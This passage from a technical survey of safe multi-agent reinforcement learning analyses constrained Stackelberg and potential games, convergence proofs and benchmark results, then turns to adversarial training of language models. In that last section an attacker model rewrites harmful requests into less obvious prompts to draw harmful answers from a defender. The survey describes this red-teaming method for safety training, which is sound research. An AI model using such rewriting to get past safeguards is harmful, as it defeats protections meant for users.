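| Racetrack | CS-MADDPG | Bi-AC, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Several times the reward of the others, over longer distances |

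The leader usually did better than the follower, as it does in the merging game. When merging, the leader sped up and left a gap behind it. In the roundabout, it often took the shorter inner lane and left the outer one to the follower.

The merge result is the clearest evidence that the caps help, because CSQ and Bi-AC both have a leader and a follower, but Bi-AC has no cap and had collisions. It doesn't show that CSQ enforces a cap better than other constrained methods would. The merge figures also come from training curves, and a few hundred merges without a collision would still be compatible with a crash rate of about 1%. Zheng and Gu attribute the racetrack result to the follower knowing the leader's action, which lets it react sooner. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian don't share actions this way, so the advantage may come from the extra information, and a fair test would give every method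 the same message.

### The condition behind the convergence proof

Zheng and Gu's convergence theorem covers CSQ when its values are stored in tables, with one entry for each state and pair of actions. Under the theorem, the reward values converge with probability 1 if the learning rates shrink suitably, training visits every entry infinitely often, and every state has at least one safe action for each car.

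The proof's main claim is that the update is a contraction, as is the recursion for the safety value function. That is, one update should shrink the largest difference between two sets of Q tables to at most γ times its size.

The claim is false for leader-follower games in general. Suppose the leader has one action in state s′ and earns 10 if the follower replies with A and 0 if it replies with B. In one set of tables, the follower values A at 1.01 and B at 1.00, so it picks A. A second set swaps these two values, so the follower picks B. The tables differ by only 0.01, but the leader's value for s′ drops from 10 to 0. With γ = 0.9, a contraction would allow the next update to change by at most 0.009, but it changes by 9.

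The proof excludes this case by also assuming that, in every state, the equilibrium gives the leader its best result among all safe pairs of actions. The theorem's list of assumptions omits this condition. The second set of tables does not meet it, because the leader gets 0 when 10 was possible.

Under this condition, the follower's reply always gives the leader the best safe result. The leader's value is therefore the highest Q₁ over all safe pairs, as if one driver controlled both cars, and the follower's preferences no longer affect it. The merging game meets the condition because the leader's 10 is the highest payoff in the table. But the proof also requires the condition to hold for every intermediate estimate during training, including the random ones at the start.

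Zero-sum games avoid the problem for a different reason. If the follower is almost indifferent between two replies, the leader must be too, because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that the corresponding update is a contraction in these games, so repeating it converges. The problem arises when a choice that hardly matters to the follower matters a great deal to the leader, which is common in traffic.

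CSQ's use of neural networks takes it further from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires infinitely many visits to every state, but positions and speeds are continuous, so training will practically never visit the same state twice. The theorem also assumes that each update changes a single entry, whereas a network changes its estimates for many states at once. Finally, trying every pair of actions infinitely often would involve infinitely many deliberate collisions, which are acceptable only in a simulator.

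A small change in an estimated cost can also make the leader's value jump. Suppose the cap is 0.5, the leader's best action has a value of 10 and an estimated cost of 0.49, and its next-best action has a value of 2. If the estimate rises to 0.51, the best action is no longer allowed and the value falls by 8, even if the follower never changes its reply. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the safe set is fixed. It also bounds only the reward values and doesn't show that the cost estimates converge, so it doesn't establish that the final policies meet their caps. CS-MADDPG, which produced the intersection and racetrack results, has no convergence theorem.

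The best recent bound for this kind of update is weaker than it first appears. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study the version without caps, with known transitions and rewards between −1 and 1. They prove that after k rounds the error is at most

6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second stays. ε is the most that one agent's value can fall when the other departs from its chosen action, so it is large exactly when one agent's choice can greatly reduce the other's value. In Jeong and Lee's test game, the follower's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.3 if the leader switches, so ε must be at least 0.5. With γ = 0.8, the second term is then at least 7.5, while any two value tables within the paper's general limits differ by at most 10. The errors in the test shrank steadily, so the update worked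 much better than the theorem guarantees.

### When the limit is the wrong policy

Even if the update converges, the result may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) analyses the one-step update that Bi-AC shares with an earlier planning method. The update evaluates a new leader action while keeping the follower's estimates of future reward fixed. But those estimates depend on the leader's policy, so a new policy would change them and possibly the follower's reply. The limit is therefore the leader's best policy against a follower with outdated estimates, and the paper shows that this policy can perform poorly against the real follower.

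A stationary equilibrium may also not exist. In one published example with two rooms, the leader earns 1 for every step that the follower stays in the same room. The follower gains a little by leaving voluntarily and loses more if the leader throws it out. The leader can keep the follower in room A by throwing it out whenever it is in room B. With γ = 0.9, this policy earns the leader 10 if the run starts in A but 9 if it starts in B. The opposite policy, which keeps the follower in B, earns 9 from A and 10 from B. The usual definition of a stationary equilibrium requires a single policy that is best from both rooms, so this game has none. An engineer who knows where runs start can work around this by maximising the leader's average return over those starts.

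Kudo and Akimoto's algorithm changes the leader's policy only after checking, against the follower's true best response, that no state becomes worse for the leader. The leader's values therefore never fall, and they always converge. However, the values they converge to are guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if the leader cares solely about immediate reward (Pareto-optimal means that no other policy is better in one state without being worse in another). The algorithm also requires knowledge of the transition rule and the follower's best responses, and it has no caps.

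### Threats that are never carried out

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) prove in *Oracles & Followers* that training a leader against a follower that always plays its true best response can also fail. Their example repeats the following game, where the first number is the leader's payoff.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

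The leader remembers only the follower's last action. Its best policy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the follower did last. The follower's best response is to always cooperate, so the leader gets 0 in every round, the highest payoff available.

Tit-for-tat works because the leader threatens to defect after the follower defects. But a follower that best-responds to it never defects, so the leader never carries out the threat and gets no evidence that it is useful. Under any policy without the threat, the follower always defects. The leader then repeatedly sees that, after a defection, cooperating earns −2 and defecting earns −3. Learning therefore removes the threat, and the leader ends up with −2 in every round. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove this for tabular Q-learning and a basic policy gradient method, and no choice of learning rate or discount factor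 avoids it.

CSQ's one-step search has the same limitation. After a defection, the leader does better in that step by cooperating, so a leader that commits one step at a time cannot sustain tit-for-tat's threat of retaliation. A driver who brakes gently to discourage tailgating relies on the same kind of threat.

The proposed fix lets the leader experience the effect of its threat. At the start of each training episode, the follower's algorithm presents states to the leader and records its actions. The leader gets no reward during this part. The follower then works out its best response, and the real game begins. If the leader responds to a defection with "defect" in the first part, a whole game of cooperation follows, so ordinary reinforcement learning can credit that response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that the leader's problem becomes a single-agent decision problem with hidden information,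 whose optimal policy is part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, but not that a neural network will find that policy.

The repair also fails easily. When the leader could tell the questions from the real game, it answered them as if it would play tit-for-tat, then defected in every round of the game. Rewarding the leader while the follower was still learning made the leader favour policies that followers quickly learn to respond to. Letting the follower keep its old policy between the leader's updates sometimes left both players at the outcome the follower preferred.

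Asking the leader what it would do in each state can be efficient in small games. Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained one follower against random leaders, with the leader's answers as part of its input, so that it could respond to a new leader without retraining. On 12 repeated games with five states each, training took about 50,000 steps, compared with 1.28 billion for an earlier evolutionary method with similar reported results. These games needed only five questions, one per state. In traffic, a follower could not ask another car what it would do in every situation, so it would have to generalise from a sample of answers.

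Large pretrained models raise a further difficulty. *CoNav-UAV* (2026) is a method for drones that cooperate at two altitudes. Its leader is a vision-language model with fixed weights, and its follower is a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. The paper notes that the follower's best response can be neither differentiated nor queried, which rules out both the gradient methods and the repair above, so the method alternates between updating the leader and updating the follower.

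### Smoother followers

Another way to obtain convergence is to rule out sudden changes in the follower's reply. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) assumes that each agent has exactly one best response to any policy of the other, and that this response changes gradually. If the leader's policy changes by δ, the follower's best response changes by at most d_F · δ. If the follower's policy changes by δ, the leader's best response changes by at most d_L · δ. One round of alternating best responses therefore multiplies the difference between any two starting policies by at most d_L · d_F. If this product is below 1, there is a unique equilibrium, and the process converges to it from any starting point.

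The follower that switches between A and B breaks this assumption because its reply jumps. He and colleagues smooth such jumps with a softmax rule, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(α · its value). With α = 1, changing the follower's values for A and B from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) lowers the probability of A only from 50.25% to 49.75%, so the leader loses 0.05 instead of 10. With α = 100, the follower comes closer to always picking its best action, but the leader loses 4.6.

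An entropy bonus, as in the regularised price methods, has a similar effect. He and colleagues prove that the bonus makes best responses change gradually, with constants d_L and d_F that are inversely proportional to its strength. Doubling the bonus for both agents therefore cuts the product d_L · d_F to a quarter. A weak bonus may still leave the product above 1, and a strong one changes the game the agents are solving.

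When the product is below 1, convergence can be fast. If each agent has five actions and both constants are 0.5, He and colleagues' bound guarantees a leader policy within 0.1 of the equilibrium after five rounds (the greatest possible distance is 2). But each round requires both agents to solve a full reinforcement learning problem, and α may have to be very large.

What the process converges to matters more for safety. He and colleagues define equilibrium so that the leader's policy is its best response to the follower's fixed policy. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, so in the merging game it also allows the outcome in which the leader yields and the follower goes. The merging game doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it shows that the definition leaves out the advantage of commitment, which was the reason for having a leader.

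The model also has no cost caps, and adding them could bring the jumps back, because an action can suddenly leave the safe set. He and colleagues tested their approach on simulated electricity tariffs, with a utility as leader and groups of customers as followers. Learning made prices less volatile. This is some evidence that the method is stable in a large problem, but it provides no evidence about accidents.

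### Followers who make mistakes

All the methods so far assume that the follower maximizes its reward, exactly or nearly. In the original merging game, though, a committed leader has no reason to change if the follower occasionally makes mistakes. If the follower yields only 90% of the time, the cars crash in 10% of merges, but the leader still gets more reward by going than by yielding. The leader would start to yield only if the follower failed to yield in more than one merge in six.

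The leader's cap doesn't prevent this, because the two-level problem computes the leader's cost against π₂*, the follower's perfect best response. A perfect follower always yields, so the computed crash rate is zero, which satisfies any cap. The obvious remedy is to compute the cost against the follower the leader will actually face, which requires a model of that follower's mistakes.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) lets the follower choose any action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best one, and has the leader plan for the worst of these. This works well for near-ties. If the follower's values are 1.01 and 1.00, a margin of 0.02 is enough to stop the leader from counting on the 10. The model is much less useful for the merge. When the leader goes, the follower gets 5 for yielding and −20 for going, a difference of 25. With any margin below 25, the model rules out a crash,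 so the robust leader still goes.

The same paper describes the quantal response model, which gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely. The softmax rule is one version. In the merge, α = 0.088 reproduces the 10% error rate. The leader's cap now counts the crashes, and if it allows fewer than 10%, the leader has to go less often or yield. But the result depends heavily on α. With α = 1, the model predicts one crash in 72 billion merges. The softmax rule makes serious mistakes rare, which is reasonable for a driver who weighs the options but not for one who is looking at a phone. An engineer who chooses α to make training converge, or fits it to small everyday decisions, could badly underestimate the danger.

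The leader can make mistakes too. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which the leader picks its first action with probability p. The leader earns 3 + p if p is below one half and 1 + p if p is above, because the follower switches its reply at that point. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the standard definition assumes that it chooses the reply that is better for the leader, who then earns 3.5. A learned policy is never that exact. The leader earns only 1.51 at p = 0.51 but 3.45 at p = 0.45, so it is worth giving up 0.05 by staying below one half to avoid losing about 2.

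This sensitivity gets worse with several followers, because they may settle on any of several equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that the set of these equilibria can change sharply with the leader's policy, and that the leader's preferred equilibrium may be bad for all the followers. The paper therefore advises against relying on the followers to choose that equilibrium.

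The most cautious option is to require the leader's cap to hold no matter what the follower does. This needs no model of mistakes and no message between the cars, but in the merging game it forces the leader to yield and earn at most 5. If both cars follow this rule, both yield and neither gets through.

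## Several agents under one shared limit

In the leader-follower model, each car had its own cap, so one car could push costs onto the other. Other limits apply to a whole group. If three robots carry a crate that must not hit a wall, each robot's choice changes what the other two can safely do. Because of this coupling, the argument for why penalizing violations works with a single agent no longer holds, and the agents can end up in an equilibrium that is safe but wasteful.

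### A game with one cap

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with a shared cost c(s, a) and a cap d, where a is the joint action. Let Jᵢ(π) be agent i's expected return under the joint policy π, and let C(π) be the expected total cost. A joint policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. A feasible π is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′ with C(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ d,

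Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

Limiting agents to feasible changes can create many new equilibria. Suppose crashes don't affect the rewards in the merging game. A car that goes earns 10, and a car that yields earns 5 if the other goes and nothing otherwise. Without a cap, both cars always go. Now suppose a shared cap allows crashes in at most 5% of merges. If the cars go with probabilities p and q, the cap requires pq ≤ 0.05. Going always earns more than yielding, so each car does best by going as often as the cap permits, and every pair with pq = 0.05 is an equilibrium. For example, if the first car uses up the allowance by always going, the second can go only 5% of the time, and the reverse holds if the second car does so first.

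Most convergence proofs for such games assume a potential game, in which a single function Φ records every agent's gain from changing its own policy:

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

If all agents share one reward, Φ is their common return. The original merging game is also a potential game, with Φ equal to −15 if both cars go, 10 if one goes and 0 if both yield.

Alatur and colleagues, who introduced constrained Markov potential games, prove that the feasible policy with the highest Φ is a generalized Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain from a feasible change, that change would raise Φ by the same amount, which is impossible because Φ is already as high as the cap allows. The designer therefore only has to maximise one function under one cap, which looks like the one-agent problem, where the duality gap is zero.

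### Why a price on violations can fail

The problem is different because the agents randomise independently. Alatur and colleagues show this with a one-step game. Agents A and B each choose action 1 or 2, and both receive the reward in the table. If both choose action 2, there is also a cost of 1. The expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 3 | 2 |
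| **A chooses 2** | 2 | 4 (cost 1) |

Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B choose action 2. The expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq, and the cap is pq ≤ 0.5. The agents do best at the cap, pq = 0.5, where the expected reward is 4.5 − p − q. This is highest when p = q ≈ 0.71, which gives a reward of about 3.09.

Now replace the cap with a price λ. The agents maximise

3 − p − q + 3pq − λ(pq − 0.5).

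This is linear in p when q is fixed and linear in q when p is fixed, so some pair of definite actions is always optimal. If both agents choose action 1, the value is 3 + 0.5λ. If both choose action 2, it is 4 − 0.5λ. A mismatch is always worse than both choosing action 1. The price player minimizes the larger of the two values by setting λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The duality gap is 3.5 − 3.09, or 0.41.

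At this penalty weight, the agents are indifferent between a safe pair of actions with a reward of only 3 and a pair that reaches twice the safety limit. No penalty weight leads them to a reward of 3.09. Alatur and colleagues found a similar problem in a grid world where two agents were allowed to collide in at most 10% of runs: in one solution of the penalized problem, the agents collided every time.

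Averaging doesn't fix the method either. When the Lagrange multiplier hovers around 1, both agents switch between the two actions together. If each agent then averages its own behaviour, it chooses action 2 half the time, independently of the other, and they earn only 2.75.

The agents can reach an expected reward of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 by sharing a coin flip, with both choosing action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. The expected cost is 0.5. Neither agent gains by deviating, because a mismatch earns 2, so this is a correlated equilibrium. It shows that the priced problem computes the best result for agents that can coordinate their randomness.

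Agents can sometimes vary their actions over time instead of flipping a shared coin. If they play the game repeatedly with γ = 0.5, the first round carries half of the total weight. Both can then choose action 2 in the first round and action 1 in every later round, which gives a weighted average reward of 3.5 and a cost of 0.5. With γ = 0.05, the first round carries 95% of the weight, and the weighted average reward can't exceed 3.18. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) states a theorem that the duality gap is zero for cooperating agents with memory but no shared randomness, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The repeated game with γ = 0.05 is a counterexample, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

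Without a coin, the one-step game has many equilibria. If q is at least 0.5, the reward rises with p at the rate 3q − 1, which is positive, so A raises p as far as the cap allows. B likewise raises q if p is at least 0.5. Every pair with pq = 0.5 is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium. The reward at these equilibria ranges from 3.0, when one agent always chooses action 2, to 3.09.

### Taking turns

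Since pricing can fail, Alatur and colleagues search for an equilibrium directly. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, starts from a feasible joint policy and repeats three steps:

1. Each agent works out its best feasible policy while the others' policies stay fixed. This is a constrained Markov decision process with one agent, so price methods work again.
2. The agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the others keep theirs.
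3. If no agent can gain more than ε/2, the algorithm stops.

Every policy the algorithm produces stays within the cap, and each change raises Φ by more than ε/2. With n agents, runs of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH, so the algorithm stops within 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is 400 rounds. The algorithm guarantees that, at the last iterate, no agent can gain more than ε by a feasible change.

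The solver in the first step must never return a policy that breaks the cap, even slightly. If it does, the algorithm can get stuck at an infeasible joint policy.

Agents that don't know the transition rule have to estimate it from samples. If a simulator can produce the next state from any state and action, the number of samples needed grows like H⁸/(ε³ζ²), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the numbers of agents, states and actions. Halving the error ε takes 8 times as many samples, and doubling the run length H takes 256 times as many. If there is no such simulator and the agents must also explore safely, the number grows like H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²).

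The safety margins ζ and c both involve a strong assumption. Each agent must have a policy that keeps the cost at least ζ below the cap, whatever the others do. A car in the merging game can do this by yielding. A robot carrying a crate with two others probably can't, because the other two may be strong enough to push the crate into the wall. For safe exploration, each agent must also be able to obtain such a policy, with margin c, whenever the others' policies change.

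The result also depends heavily on the starting point. In the one-step game, if both agents start with action 1, neither can gain by changing alone, and they stay at a reward of 3. If A starts with action 1 and B with action 2, they earn 2. Then either A moves to action 2 half the time or B moves to action 1, and both changes lead to 3. CA-CMPG therefore ends at 3 from every safe start without randomness. Alatur and colleagues suggest finding a feasible start under a single cap by minimising the cost, which gives a start of this kind.

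### Learning at the same time

Taking turns requires a schedule and a way to compare gains, which competing firms might not agree on. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all agents learn at once. Each agent sees the state, its own action and reward, and the shared cost, but not the others' actions or policies. Their algorithm, iProxCMPG, approximates the following update from the current joint policy πₜ:

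maximise Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η), subject to C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ d.

Here ‖π − πₜ‖ is the distance between policies π and πₜ, η is a step size and β is a small reserve. For a small enough η, the added squared-distance terms make each update an easy problem with a single solution, even though neither Φ nor C is well-behaved. These terms also tighten the cap for policies far from the current one.

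The agents don't know Φ and don't need to, because when an agent changes only its own policy, Φ changes exactly as that agent's return does. If the estimated cost is within a slightly relaxed limit, each agent takes a step that raises its own return. Otherwise, it takes a step that lowers the shared cost. In both cases it stays near its part of πₜ. The cost can briefly exceed the cap during these steps.

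Jordan and colleagues prove that at least one policy during the run is within ε of an equilibrium after about 1/ε⁴ steps with exact gradients, or about 1/ε⁷ samples with estimated ones. With estimated gradients, halving the error therefore takes about 128 times as many samples. The guarantee does not cover the last policy. It also requires that learning starts strictly below the cap, that a nearby policy has some slack at every stage, and that runs can begin in any state a policy might reach. The agents are less independent than the name suggests, because the analysis has all of them draw the same random number to decide which intermediate policy to keep.

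The two tests were small. In one, up to eight factories chose between clean and dirty production, and in the other, small producers sold electricity to a grid. Training converged in both, and the factories approximately met their limit.

### Shared signals and competing players

Giving the agents a common signal avoids the gap and allows a wider range of games, because the game no longer needs a potential function. Jordan and colleagues report that Chen, Ma and Zhou defined correlated equilibria for general constrained Markov games in 2022 and gave a primal-dual algorithm for learning them, which updates policies and Lagrange multipliers together. The multipliers can work here because a signal lets the group mix any two joint policies, as a single agent can. However, every agent must receive the signal in deployment.

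Signals may even be necessary when states are continuous. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, note that such games may have no Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. They prove that a weak correlated equilibrium exists if costs and transitions vary smoothly enough with the actions and each player can always meet its own limits with a fixed margin. "Weak" means that a player must accept or refuse the signal before seeing its recommendation. Similarly, a driver who promises to obey a traffic light before seeing its colour might still gain by going when it turns out to be red. The result doesn't include a learning algorithm.

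*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a learning algorithm for two players who have opposite goals but share one budget. The algorithm penalizes both players at the same rate for what they use. After T episodes, the total shortfall from equilibrium play and the total amount by which the players exceed the budget are each at most proportional to √T, so the bound on the average per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. These bounds hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

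Pricing works in this game because neither player's actions affect the other's state, and the cost is the sum of what each player uses alone. The cap is therefore linear in the players' visit frequencies, whereas the cap in the one-step game involved the product pq. These conditions also mean that the theorem can't cover collisions, which depend on where both players are. Because the bound is on the total, going over the cap in one episode can be offset by staying under it in another.

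| Method | Game | To halve the error | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-CMPG with a simulator | Potential | 8 times the samples | Any one agent can keep the group within the cap |
| CA-CMPG with safe exploration | Potential | 32 times the samples | Each agent can also obtain a policy that does so |
| iProxCMPG | Potential | 128 times the samples | Runs can start in any reachable state |
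| Ding and colleagues | Two players, zero-sum | 4 times the episodes | Separate states, additive cost |

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

All four results in the table are for problems with finitely many states. For robots, the standard methods are MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) describe both in *SafeDiSTL*.

In MACPO, the agents update their neural networks one after another, and each takes account of the updates that earlier agents have just made. Each agent maximises its estimated improvement in reward, subject to the cap on estimated cost and a limit on how far its policy may move in one update. If no update within that limit can meet the cap, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a simpler method, a penalty on the estimated cost.

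An idealised version of MACPO has bounds on reward improvement and on cost at every update. The practical version loses these bounds because it replaces exact quantities with samples and approximations, and MAPPO-Lagrangian never had them. Li and Azizan point out that even the idealised version has no proof that the policies converge. Steady improvement also doesn't guarantee a good result. For example, if both agents choose action 1 in the one-step game, neither can improve the result by changing its action alone.

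### Two policies for each agent

Li and Azizan's method replaces the cap on average cost with the rule h(x) ≥ 0 in every state x. The agents share one reward, and each has two policies. Its *safety policy* ignores reward and helps the group stay safe for as long as possible. Its *task policy* pursues reward within the limits that the safety policies set. The full procedure, multi-agent dual policy iteration, improves both policies together.

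The algorithm starts with the safety policies. It computes the safety value V of the current joint safety policy, which is zero or more in exactly the states from which that policy keeps the group safe forever. The agents then update one at a time, in random order. In every state, each agent picks the action that leads to the highest V, given the new actions of the agents that have already updated and the old actions of the rest. With four agents and ten actions each, this means checking 40 actions per state instead of 10,000 combinations. No update can lower V in any state, and V can't rise forever, so the process converges.

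The algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium for safety, which means that no agent can make the group safer by changing its policy alone. It may still label a state unsafe when the group could survive it. Suppose two robots carry a table towards a pillar and can miss it only if both step left. If their current safety policies make both walk straight on, neither robot can help by changing alone, so neither changes, and the algorithm wrongly labels the state unsafe. It therefore errs on the side of caution, and the states it identifies as safe may be only part of the largest controlled invariant set. Which part it finds depends on the initial policies and the order of updates.

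The agents then update their task policies. In states that the group hasn't yet identified as safe, each task policy copies the safety policy. In safe states, the agents again update one at a time. Each agent considers only actions that lead to a state with V ≥ 0, given what the others are currently doing, and picks the one with the highest immediate reward plus discounted future return.

The first agent's greedy action cannot leave the next agent with no safe choice. When a state first counts as safe, the task policies there are copies of the safety policies, so the joint action is safe. Each agent then changes its action only if the joint action stays safe, so the next agent can always keep its current action. Because later updates to the safety policies never lower V, a safe joint action remains safe.

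Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalized Nash equilibrium and keep the group safe when it starts from any state in the identified set. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and exact calculation of both value functions. It does not require a feasible start, because the method finds the safe states itself, and this is an advantage over CA-CMPG and iProxCMPG.

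For robots, Li and Azizan approximate the procedure with neural networks in an algorithm called MADAC. Continuous actions can't be checked one by one, so MADAC replaces the strict exclusion of unsafe actions with a Lagrange multiplier for each agent. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the convergence guarantee does not in general carry over to MADAC. They also argue against learning the safe set before the task, because the networks would then evaluate the task policy in situations that were rare during safety training. *Turning Safety into Competence* recommends that order for a single robot. Which approach works better probably depends on how widely the safety training explores.

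The tests used three simulated robots and divided each robot's joints among two to four agents, which gave six tasks with five training runs each.

| Robot | Agents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 2 or 3 | Body angle within ±0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker | 2 or 3 | Body height 1.0 to 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Body height 0.2 to 1.0, limited tilt, no contact with walls |

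Li and Azizan publish training curves instead of final scores. In these curves, HAPPO and HASAC, which have no safety constraints, broke the limits heavily on all six tasks. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on Half Cheetah but broke the limits more often on the other two robots. MACPO never completely avoided violations, even on Half Cheetah. On the Ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC with far fewer violations.

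Some of this advantage may have little to do with equilibria. MADAC is built on HASAC, while MAPPO-Lagrangian belongs to the same family of algorithms as HAPPO, and HASAC earned much more reward than HAPPO on the Ant when there was no safety limit. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were also designed to limit average costs rather than to satisfy a limit in every state. MADAC heavily violated the speed limit early in training on Half Cheetah, so it isn't suitable for learning on a real robot.

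### Dividing the blame for a violation

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian give every agent the same cost signal. Suppose three robots are pushing a crate that starts to drift towards an obstacle. The best correction may be for one robot to push sideways while the other two carry on. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all back off, and the crate stops moving.

SafeDiSTL divides the cost among agents according to their influence on safety. It tracks the worst violation so far in a run and assigns a cost only when a worse one occurs. It then uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each agent's action at that moment affected the safety margin over the whole run. If the worst violation grows by 0.3 and three robots' influences are in the ratio 4:1:1, they are assigned costs of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which still average 0.3. The penalty weight on violations depends on the undivided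 cost, so dividing the cost doesn't change how strict the limit is.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with six training runs each. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a violation. The last row shows completed trips in a traffic network with a congestion limit, relative to MAPPO, which has no limit. The "equal shares" column shows the best result from several versions of SafeDiSTL that divide the cost equally.

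| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal shares | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate, one obstacle | 8.8 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Crate, two obstacles | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Crate, three obstacles | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Four agents staying in contact | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 12.0 | 43.9 |
| Traffic, completed trips | 100 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 78.6 | 71.4 |

Dividing the cost among agents according to their influence clearly helped on the crate and contact tasks. It did not help in traffic, where the equal-shares version completed more trips and exceeded the congestion limit about as rarely. A likely reason is that each traffic agent controls its own inflow, so a general instruction to admit fewer cars suits all of them.

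None of these policies is close to safe. With one obstacle, the crate still came too close to it in 18% of SafeDiSTL's runs, and with three obstacles, it came too close to an obstacle in 83%. The method measures the size of an action's effect but not its direction, so a robot that pulled the crate away from the obstacle can be assigned as much cost as one that pushed it closer. There is no convergence theorem, and Zheng and colleagues note that the divided costs do not give an unbiased estimate of the original cost gradient.

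### When the equilibrium is a poor outcome

Even an algorithm that always finds a generalized Nash equilibrium could find one that gives the agents less reward than they could get. In the one-step game, another equilibrium has each agent choose action 2 with probability one third, which makes each agent indifferent between its actions and gives a reward of 2.67. Rewards at the equilibria without a signal therefore range from 2.67 to 3.09, while 3.5 is possible with a signal.

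Choosing a fair equilibrium doesn't help much either. In the merging game with a 5% crash allowance, there is an equilibrium in which one car always goes and earns 10, while the other earns 5.25. In the equal equilibrium, each car goes 22% of the time and earns only 3.10, less than either car earns in the unequal one, because both cars often yield at the same time.

The factories in Jordan and colleagues' test have a similar problem. Dirty production earns 4 per round and clean production earns 2, but if any factory is dirty, all of them pay a tax of 4 in the next round. If the others are dirty, a factory that switches to clean production still pays the tax and earns 2 less. It is therefore an equilibrium for every factory to pollute, and each then earns nothing after the first round, while a factory in a clean round with clean neighbours earns 2. The cap in this test doesn't prevent this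 outcome, because it limits clean production to keep output up.

A designer could pick the best equilibrium by maximising Φ under the cap, but Alatur and colleagues explain that this becomes intractable as the number of agents grows, and CA-CMPG isn't guaranteed to find that equilibrium. When the agents have different rewards, the highest Φ may not give the highest total reward.

A shared signal is often the better remedy if the designer also decides what happens when it fails. If the agents in the one-step game lose their common coin and each flips its own, the reward falls to 2.75 and the cost falls to 0.25, still within the cap. But if two merging cars lose their traffic light and each flips a coin, they crash in a quarter of merges.

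## Training language models as attacker and defender

People attack a chatbot by rewording a forbidden request until the chatbot answers it. An engineer can bound the force of a push on a robot, but nobody can list every prompt that might succeed against a chatbot, so researchers train a second language model to search for such prompts. Safety training then resembles the game between a controller and a disturbance, except that the moves are texts and another model scores them.

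### One round of the game

Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from a dataset, labeled as harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed as a less obvious prompt with the same intent. The defender, the model that users will eventually talk to, sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

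Without the harmless seeds, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites these seeds to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses.

In Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, the defender gets 1 point for a safe reply and −1 for a harmful one, plus or minus 0.5 for the right or wrong decision about refusing. (MAGIC has no connection with the robot-control method MAGICS.)

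| Defender's reply | Harmful seed | Harmless seed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker gets the negative of these scores, plus a reward for correct formatting. The game has no cap on the rate of harmful replies, so the weights alone determine how harm trades off against refusals.

### Three designs

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame.

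| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One model in both roles | Two models | Two models |
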